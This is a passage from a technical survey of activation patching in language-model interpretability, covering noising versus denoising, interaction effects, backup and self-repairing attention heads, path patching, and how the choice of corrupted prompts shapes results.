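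The reading fits the two logic gates well, since each component of the OR circuit is sufficient but not necessary, and each component of the AND circuit is necessary but not sufficient. The reading needs more care in a network with several layers, as another imaginary circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. In this circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

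Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the neuron also depends on the word "Peace". The neuron does not perform the task by itself, however, since its saved activation comes from a clean run in which the head had already contributed to it. Denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that together carry everything the later layers need, whereas noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

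A null result is just as easy to misread. Noising a component may have no effect because a redundant component does the same job, and denoising an essential component may have no effect because it belongs to an AND circuit whose other parts are also needed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also criticises inferring "these components are the mechanism" from "patching these components changes the behaviour", because the first claim requires that no other route could do the same job. It recommends Heimersheim and Nanda's practice of testing with both noising and denoising as a partial remedy.

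Whether an activation counts as "sufficient" or "necessary" also depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Swapping the labels and reversing the output measure exchanges the pure and total indirect effects, so an activation that was sufficient for answering "Mary" becomes necessary for answering "John". Both terms describe how a component relates to one behaviour on one pair of prompts, with the rest of the model in a particular state.

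Some researchers test sufficiency by patching and necessity by ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block model, that the result of patching depends on the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts, while the result of ablation depends on the size of its activation on one prompt. Suppose a component adds its activation directly to the output, and the activation is 11 on the clean prompt and 10 on the corrupted one. Denoising raises the output by 1, while setting the activation to zero in the corrupted run lowers it by 10. The component doesn't interact with anything, so a mismatch between patching and ablation is not by itself evidence of an interaction.

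### Interaction as curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derived a formula for the size of the interaction. It uses three quantities:

- δ_M is the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt.
- δ_B is the corresponding change in what the bypass carries at the point where the component writes to the residual stream.
- Ψ is the function that the rest of the network applies to the stream at that point to produce the output measure.

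The stream's value is z' in the corrupted run, z' + δ_M in the denoising run, z' + δ_B in the noising run, and z' + δ_M + δ_B in the clean run. These four values are the corners of a parallelogram. Every point in it has the form z' + sδ_M + tδ_B, where s and t run from 0 to 1.

The pure indirect effect is the change in Ψ as s goes from 0 to 1 with t held at 0. The total indirect effect is the same change with t held at 1. They differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes as t increases, and second derivatives measure such changes in slope. Adding these up over the whole parallelogram gives

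interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average over the parallelogram of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ. In words, the interaction is the two activation changes multiplied together through the average curvature of the downstream function.

The sign of the interaction depends on how Y combines M and B. Suppose M and B are single numbers that each go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean prompt. The function Y = M × B behaves like the AND circuit. Its mixed second derivative is +1, and multiplying this by the changes in M and B gives an interaction of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The function Y = M + B − M × B behaves like the OR circuit, and its mixed second derivative and interaction are both −1.

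The formula also implies that the interaction is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature in the parallelogram. If the curvature stays the same, halving both activation changes cuts this limit to a quarter. The interaction is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unaffected. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes add together, which always happens when the downstream function is linear, with or without a constant term. Sources of curvature in real transformers include the normalisation steps, the nonlinear functions in MLP layers, and the attention weights.

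Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the role of distance by gradually moving the patched activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Its sign varied by head, and was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. The distance between the activations cannot predict this sign, which depends on the curvature and the directions of the two changes.

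### Why compiled models rarely show it

Some benchmarks for circuit discovery use transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that translates a short human-written program into transformer weights. Because researchers know the program, they know which components ought to matter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs.

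This happens because Tracr keeps a program's variables apart. Each variable has its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all the others, and an operation takes in only the variables that the program assigns to it. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads another value that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts. In the other 30 programs, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

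On most of these programs, noising and denoising must give the same result. A discovery method can therefore score well on them without being tested on the redundancy and dependence that make the two results differ in a trained language model.

### How far the rankings diverge

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also compared how a model's attention heads rank by each of the two indirect effects. They averaged each effect over many prompt pairs and calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives results for GPT-2 small.

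| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Greater-than (complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year) | The first year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | All names are resampled, and none repeats | 0.509 |

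The correlation was 0.603 on a gender bias task from Vig and colleagues. It was even lower in larger models on the two tasks at the bottom of the table, falling to 0.15 for indirect objects with resampled names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that the two rankings agree when the prompts are similar in meaning. The number of changed words poorly predicts whether they agree. The greater-than prompts differ in only two digits, yet the correlation is about as low as when every name changes.

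A rank correlation weights all heads equally, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order is mostly noise. A low correlation could therefore mean that the two experiments' rankings differ only for heads that hardly matter. The results for individual heads on the indirect object task rule this out, because the rankings also differ at the top.

### Backup, context-dependent and harmful heads

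Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs for these results. Each corrupted prompt had the same template as the clean one but three unrelated names. The effects below are average changes in the logit difference, with ranks in brackets from most positive (1) to most negative (144).

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
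| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 9.7 | Backup name mover | 0.154 (9) | 0.336 (11) | 0.181 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 (8) | 0.991 (3) | 0.794 |
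| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 (143) | −0.828 (143) | 0.021 |

The name movers and most of the backup name movers have negative interactions, a pattern that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call backup compensation. The most striking case is head 9.9, whose clean activation carries the answer. Inserting that activation into a run that otherwise lacks the answer raises the logit difference by 2.575. Replacing it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model still supplies most of the answer, partly through later heads that compensate for the loss.

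The effect of head 9.6 changes sign between the two runs. Inserting its clean activation into the corrupted run helps, but so does removing it from the clean run. Neither "sufficient" nor "necessary" describes such a head well. Similar reversals occur in epidemiology. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention a study in which drinking alcohol caused infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people but protected older people against it.

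The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are context-dependent. Their pure effects are close to zero, so their total effects consist almost entirely of interaction. These heads help the model detect and use the repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to process. The S-inhibition heads follow the same pattern, with slightly larger pure effects in most cases.

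The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, have negative pure effects and positive interactions, so they do less harm when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. The harm is noticeably smaller for head 10.7, but the interaction for head 11.10 is so small that its harm is nearly the same in both settings.

The patterns do not match Wang and colleagues' groups perfectly. Only five of the eight backup name movers have negative interactions, and the interaction of head 9.7 is clearly positive. A negative interaction also doesn't show which components a head overlaps with. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. The pure effect also varies widely across prompt pairs. Its standard deviation is larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

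### What each ranking misses

If a researcher knew the circuit had 26 heads and kept the 26 with the most positive total indirect effects, they would recover 19 of the circuit's heads. These would include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, but not name mover 9.6 or three of the backup heads that help the model. A fourth helpful backup head, 10.6, would fall from 5th place to 15th.

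Ranking by pure indirect effect would recover only 14 of the 26. It would include all three name movers and seven of the backup heads, but only one (induction head 5.5) of the nine heads that detect the repetition. It would put S-inhibition head 8.6 in 133rd place, although that head has the largest total indirect effect in the model.

The union of the two lists contains 23 of the circuit's heads. The remaining three, 10.7, 11.10 and 11.2, lower the logit difference in both experiments, so they are at the bottom of both rankings. Ranking by absolute size would capture them and also place head 9.6 ninth by total indirect effect instead of 142nd. But the negative sign would suggest that 9.6 works against the right answer, even though its clean activation strongly promotes that answer on the corrupted prompt.

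Noising is more common in current work, so the usual errors are those of the total indirect effect. These errors are worst when several components of a model can supply the same answer.

### Removing the interaction or reporting it

On one view, a component's effect size should include only what that component contributes. The total indirect effect of head 8.6 is 1.214, but almost none of that appears unless the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. On this view, researchers should not attribute the full effect to the head and should instead use the pure indirect effect, which holds the bypass at its corrupted values. Vaidvanathan and colleagues partly agree, writing that anyone who wants a truly modular description of a component has to explain and control for its interactions.

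Switching to denoising is a poor way to achieve this because it would miss nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name and would still count redundant components twice. It would also make the result depend on the labels, since the pure indirect effect under one labelling is the total indirect effect under the other. A researcher could instead choose prompts so similar that the interaction almost disappears, but this misses some of the heads that a larger contrast would reveal. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the only methods guaranteed to control for interactions search over combinations of components. GPT-2 small has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, and current models have far more.

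They therefore recommend treating the interaction as a finding in its own right, a position they take from medicine. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object to the habit of treating it as a statistical nuisance. In their main example, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer but heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation therefore causes disease only while the exposure continues, so the effect is a mediated interaction. A high dose of radiation, by contrast, damages the gonads permanently and can cause infertility long after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. The distinction matters to doctors because ending the exposure after the damage has appeared would prevent the disease only in the first case.

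They also give the examples of prion diseases and clownfish. In prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, unstable proteins in the brain produce a first misfolded protein, which can cause dementia only if there are other unstable proteins for it to convert. Clownfish are all born male, and one adult male in each group becomes female. The female comes from the group of males, but she can have offspring only if there is still a male to mate with. In an analysis that removed the interaction, the female would appear to contribute nothing to reproduction.

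Ikram and VanderWeele present these cases as simplified illustrations and acknowledge that many real diseases involve both kinds of effect. All of their examples are AND cases, with positive interactions. These examples support reporting the interactions of heads such as 5.5 and 8.6, which also need something else to be present, but give no guidance on negative interactions like those of the name movers.

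Researchers have more reason to report the interaction in a network than in medicine, because they can calculate it exactly. Reporting both indirect effects takes only twice as many patched runs as reporting one, and readers can then subtract one from the other to get the interaction. However, the interaction still describes one head's relationship with the rest of the model as a whole. For example, the context-dependent heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, although they depend on the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways.

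## Direct output effects and compensation by later components

Researchers separate what a head adds directly to the output from what it changes in later heads and MLP layers to find out which of these components its effect depends on.

### Two meanings of "direct effect"

In mediation analysis, the direct effect is the part of the prompt's effect that bypasses the head. Papers on language models often use the same term for the effect of changing the head's activation while holding all later components at their values from the original run. Here the head is the treatment, and the later components are the mediators. "Direct output effect" is a less ambiguous name for this second quantity.

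The meaning of "total effect" varies in the same way. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the change in output from replacing a layer's activation and letting all later layers recompute. If the replacement comes from a corrupted prompt, this is the total indirect effect with its sign reversed.

### Computing the direct output effect

After the last layer, the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale factor σ, which measures the stream's overall size. The model then takes the dot product of the result with a fixed vector for each token, which gives that token's logit. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component, as long as σ stays fixed. Let c be a component's output, and let u be the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John". The component's contribution to the logit difference is (c · u) / σ, and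 replacing c with c' gives

direct output effect = (c' − c) · u / σ

One ordinary run of the model therefore gives the contributions of all components. Researchers call this projection direct logit attribution. McGrath and colleagues point out that only outputs written at the final position can have a direct effect, because any other output needs a later attention head to carry it there. For example, the output that a duplicate token head writes at the second "John" has a direct effect of zero.

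A researcher can also patch the connection between the component and the output, by swapping c for c' in the final residual stream and recomputing everything after it. The result differs from the projection only because σ changes too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of the difference. If σ becomes σ', then

change in logit = (σ/σ' − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ') × direct output effect

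Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that σ/σ' is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, rather than the −0.5 given by the projection, because the normalisation enlarges the contributions of all the other components. This restores more than a third of the lost 0.5. Freezing σ keeps the contributions additive, but σ must be recomputed to get the model's actual output.

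### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the influence of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver. With a clean and a corrupted prompt, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted activation. Hold all other heads at their clean activations, but let the MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute.
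3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back at its clean activation. Give the receiver the saved input, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the output with that of the ordinary clean run.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is close to the head's direct output effect. It differs from the projection because Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute, so paths from the head through MLP layers count as direct.

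A network with three heads illustrates the effects that the method separates. Head A has no direct effect on the output, but head B reads A's activation and doubles it. Head C does not read A's activation. The output measure is B + C.

| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with A corrupted and later heads recomputed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
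| Clean, with the corrupted A reaching only the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean, with the corrupted A reaching only B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising A lowers the output by 2. A's direct output effect is 0, and the entire drop comes through B. Noising B also lowers the output by 2, so adding the two effects would count the same contribution twice.

The four S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small resemble head A. None has a large direct effect on the output, but when Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all four with those from sentences where the two names' roles were reversed, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. On average, the wrong name's logit was then higher than the right name's by almost as much as it had been lower before.

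Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For two layers f₀ and f₁ with a residual stream, the output

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

becomes

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Corrupting x₃ alone changes only what f₁ receives from f₀. Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Corrupting x₃ lowers the output to 4, so the effect of f₀ through f₁ is 8. Corrupting x₁ instead lowers it to 10, so the direct output effect of f₀ is 2. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the output with a chosen set of paths corrupted is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

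They used this to test the standard account of induction heads, the heads that continue a repeated sequence, in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In this account, an induction head reads the current token directly and gets information about preceding tokens from a previous token head. They corrupted every other path into the two induction heads and measured the change in the model's loss. The account scored 28%, where 0% means it does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter. Adding routes through which first-layer heads pass on information about the same few positions raised the score to 49%, so about half of the heads' influence still came through paths the fuller account left out.

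### The Hydra effect

If later components only passed on what they received, ablating a useful component should do at least as much damage as its direct output effect, because ablation removes the component's contribution and may also disrupt components that depend on it. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the logit of the model's most likely next token. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution with the effect of replacing its output by those from 15 other prompts.

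In most layers and on most prompts, the direct contribution was larger than the effect of the ablation. McGrath and colleagues then measured the contributions of all later layers again with the ablation in place. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the likely answer in the intact model, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and these layers lowered it less after the ablation.

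The total compensation is the sum of the later layers' changes. In the middle layers, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect and the compensation were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Most of the compensation came from attention layers when the ablated layer was early, but almost all of it came from MLP layers by layer 23.

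Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might make spare capacity useful. But compensation also occurs in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components and so has an effect similar to dropout's, but they did not test this.

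### Self-repair of single heads

Whole layers are large units, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary training text, with a million tokens for most models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For each head, this value was averaged over the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect.

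Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, which was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

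Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalisation contributes to self-repair. In some Pythia models, several last-layer heads showed self-repair even though only this normalisation comes after them. For one head in Pythia-160M, ablation with activations from other text reduced the scale factor on 91% of the selected tokens, compared with 99% for ablation with an average activation and 100% for ablation with zeros. Across many layers, they estimated that rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect. They warn against treating this figure as precise because they had to cap each token's value between 0% and 100%. Elsewhere, they give 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect.

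A second mechanism was reduced erasure by individual MLP neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the head's direct output effect is x, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts, however. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

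Rushing and Nanda also propose that some heads act only if no earlier head has already done their task. In this account, the first head able to move the name does so and signals that the task is complete, which keeps later heads inactive. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began moving names. But previous token and induction heads do not seem to have backups like these, so the idea covers only some heads.

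### Opposition that lifts and backups that take over

Some of this behaviour may not be a response to damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of the seven model families it examined, each layer's output partly reversed that of the layer just before it, even in ordinary runs without ablation. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it could make the next layer push in the direction of the missing output. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers.

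*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensation is mostly opposition already present in the intact model. In each of four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their activation on a statement to their activation on its false or true counterpart, and measured the contributions of 81 later units (neurons and other directions). The contributions of 68 units changed linearly, and lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps between them with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Of these 68 units, 52 opposed the neurons' signal and 16 passed it on.

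The straight lines favour constant opposition from later components over a backup that switches on only after a failure, because the backup's response would stay flat and then rise. These results come from a single task and from units selected because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two figures are hard to compare because removing a neuron's signal shrinks the residual stream, while reversing it may not.

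Linear opposition produces compensation without any interaction. If a head adds x and a later unit always subtracts 0.7x, the head's net effect is 0.3x in both noising and denoising. Linear opposition only partly explains the results on the indirect object task. Of the ten heads that the intervention could affect, seven responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. But name mover 9.9 has a far larger effect in denoising than in noising, which linear opposition cannot explain unless the strength of the opposition depends on the prompt.

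Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small respond when the three name movers are ablated. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then repeated the ablation but held the backup heads at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backup heads therefore compensate for part of the ablation. The further drop is only about half of the 1.11 that they had added, perhaps because other heads also adjust. Wang and colleagues had already found that the negative name movers reduce the logit difference less after the same ablation.

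*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads one after another made backup heads contribute more and reduced the opposition from copy-suppression heads almost to zero. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the copy-suppression heads still responded but the backup heads did not. The backup heads probably react to changes that reach them through other components.

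*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model depended on what the ablated block had computed, not only on the size of the disturbance.

### Important components with little ablation effect

A component can therefore supply much of the answer in the intact model even though ablating it has almost no effect. The table compares four kinds of component.

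| Component | Direct output effect | Effect of ablating it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover with a working backup | Large | Small |
| Idle backup head | Small | Small |
| S-inhibition head | Small | Large |
| Head whose output a later component erases | Large | Small |

The first and last rows look the same, but the components play different roles. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is x + f, where x is the component's contribution and f is the response of a later component. With complete erasure, f is always −x, so the output is zero with or without the component. With a perfect backup, f is zero when x is present and takes the value of x when x is missing, so the output is always x. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to examine f in the intact model, where it is −x under erasure and zero with a backup.

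A small ablation effect alone is not evidence of compensation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* constructs cases with no repair mechanism in which patching any one of several components flips a decision but ablating it does not. For example, suppose two components each contribute 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, and the model answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 0.5. Patching one component's corrupted value into the clean run gives a sum of 0, so the answer changes to "no". Setting that component to zero gives a sum of 1, so the answer stays "yes".

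### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers found the same difficulty in the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. In the theory's simplest form, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) takes two standard objections to this theory and applies them to neural networks.

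Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering doesn't depend on either individual throw. In preemption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's gets there. Her throw is clearly the cause, but the bottle would still have shattered without it.

Mueller and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) both treat backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Mueller adds that ablation would find the first cause and miss only the backup, but this holds only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensates fully, ablating either component alone has no effect, so ablation misses both. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where similar contributions usually add up and each remains detectable.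 The OR connections that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small are consistent with simultaneous overdetermination, but a primary component with a backup could produce the same results.

Lifted opposition resembles a different puzzle in Mueller's paper, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, yet the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. The boulder endangers the hiker along one path and prompts the escape along another, and these effects cancel. Strong effects at every link of a chain therefore don't guarantee an effect from one end to the other. Complete erasure has the same structure, and path patching can measure each path separately.

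### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to prevent later components from responding. McGrath and colleagues suggest Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality as a guide. In that theory, we may hold some facts as they actually were while we remove a possible cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw counts as a cause. Similarly, freezing later components at their original values lets us count a name mover as a cause. However, this measurement misses heads that work only through later heads, and it counts in full outputs that the model then erases. Rushing and Nanda suggest a milder remedy, which is to freeze only the normalisation and avoid ablation with zeros. This removes one source of repair and leaves the others in place.

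Mueller recommends extending Heimersheim and Nanda's combination of noising and denoising to cases without matched prompts. The combination detects name movers well but can miss an idle backup, whose saved activation contains little of the answer because another head was already supplying it. For example, backup head 9.0 has almost no effect in either the noising or the denoising experiment. Gong and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They construct a model in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects until the primary component fails.

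To find backup heads, the researchers first ablated the known primary heads and then ranked the other heads by how much the effect of ablating each one had grown. For the eight backup heads, this ranking scored 0.941 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Freezing the normalisation raised the score to 0.983. When the researchers instead began by ablating other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the method does not simply pick out heads that react to any disturbance.

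This works only if the researcher already knows which components to remove first. It was also less accurate in twelve further tests, where the rank correlation between the score and the repair that each head carried averaged only 0.12. Testing each component against many sampled sets of others would not require a known starting set, but *Slaying the Hydra* notes that every set requires another run of the model, which takes a lot of compute in large networks.

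Rushing and Nanda suggest that compensation is less of a problem for researchers who only want to know which components belong in a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head will often still stand out after compensation hides part of its effect. The three name movers are an exception, since the model performs almost as well without them.

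## The choice of contrasting prompts

The choice of prompts can hide the effect of a component that matters, just as later components can. Patching detects only the effects of differences between the two prompts. If a component has the same activation on both, its two indirect effects are zero, however much the model relies on it. For this reason, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) write in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", a point they credit to earlier work on evaluating circuits.

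### Several contrasts for one task

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied how language models count letters. One of their clean prompts is "The number of a's in apple is", for which the right answer is 1. They built three kinds of corrupted prompt:

| What changes | Corrupted prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The word | The number of a's in ada is | 2 |
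| The letter | The number of p's in apple is | 2 |
| Both | The number of p's in ada is | 0 |

Suppose a prompt asks how many times "a" appears in "apple". Changing the word to "ada" or the letter to "p" changes the right answer from 1 to 2, but the two changes test different components. A component that encodes only which letter to count has the same activation on "apple" and "ada", so it can't show an effect when the word changes. Likewise, changing the letter can't reveal the effect of a component that encodes only how the word is spelled.

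The position of the change matters too. The templates always put the letter before the word, and attention heads don't read later positions, so when only the word changes, patching any activation before the word has no effect. When only the letter changes, activations can differ at every position from the letter onwards, including at the word, where the model might check the spelling for that letter.

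Datta and colleagues used all three contrasts on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and found no attention head that clearly specialised in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. Small effects, mostly below 5% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, were scattered over many layers. This null result is more informative than one from a single contrast, which could have missed heads that respond only to the other kind of change.

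Multiple-choice questions can also be corrupted in more than one way. Wong and colleagues used prompts that state the colour of an object, ask what colour it is, and list four options beginning "(A) white (B) grey". If the object is white, the right answer is A. A researcher can change the answer to B by swapping the letters, giving "(B) white (A) grey", or by swapping the colours, giving "(A) grey (B) white". Wong and colleagues used both types of corrupted prompt.

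Their probes suggest that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B first pick the right option's place in the list and only later convert it into a letter. After they reassigned the letters, the probes at the end of the list could still identify the right option's place but not its new letter. If this account is correct, a component that stores the place should show an effect when the colours change places but little or none when the letters do. A component that produces the letter should show an effect in both cases. Comparing the two contrasts can therefore separate steps that a single contrast would mix together.

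### Keeping or removing the repeated name

Researchers have used several contrasts for the indirect object task. The table shows three ways to corrupt the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bag to".

| Corrupted prompt | Does a name repeat? | Are John and Mary still the candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bag to | Yes | Yes |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Carol gave a bag to | No | Yes |
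| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a bag to | No | No |

Zhang and Nanda used the version in the top row for their main experiments. The middle row is the design in Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, and the bottom row is the design Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared a swap of the two names with three new names, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by total indirect effect. With swapped names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26, which is the number of heads in the circuit. With three new names, induction head 5.5 ranked second. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so much of the induction heads' repeat signal stays the same, whereas new names remove it. (New names also move the activations further, which allows the larger interactions that make up most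 of these heads' effects.)

A contrast that keeps a repeated name can still reveal an induction head. Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" to "Mary", so that "Mary" was repeated instead of "John". By denoising, they detected one of the two induction heads they were looking for, but only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first two names, almost every combination of methods they tried detected all three name movers. They suggest that changing the second "John" traces information about which name is the answer, or where it is in the sentence, while changing the first two names shows where the model processes the names themselves.

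The best contrast depends on which step of the task a researcher wants to study. Studying how the model detects a repetition requires a corrupted prompt without one. Keeping a repetition in both prompts and changing which name repeats is better for studying how the model uses the repetition to choose between two names. Replacing all the names reveals more heads, but the effects combine both steps and the corrupted prompt has no right answer.

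### Causal tracing

A researcher can also corrupt the original prompt instead of writing a second one. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method for this, called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they added random noise to the input embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored the clean activations in different parts of the network and measured how much the probability of "Paris" recovered. Restoring early to middle MLP layers had the largest effects at the subject's last token, and they proposed that the model recalls the fact there.

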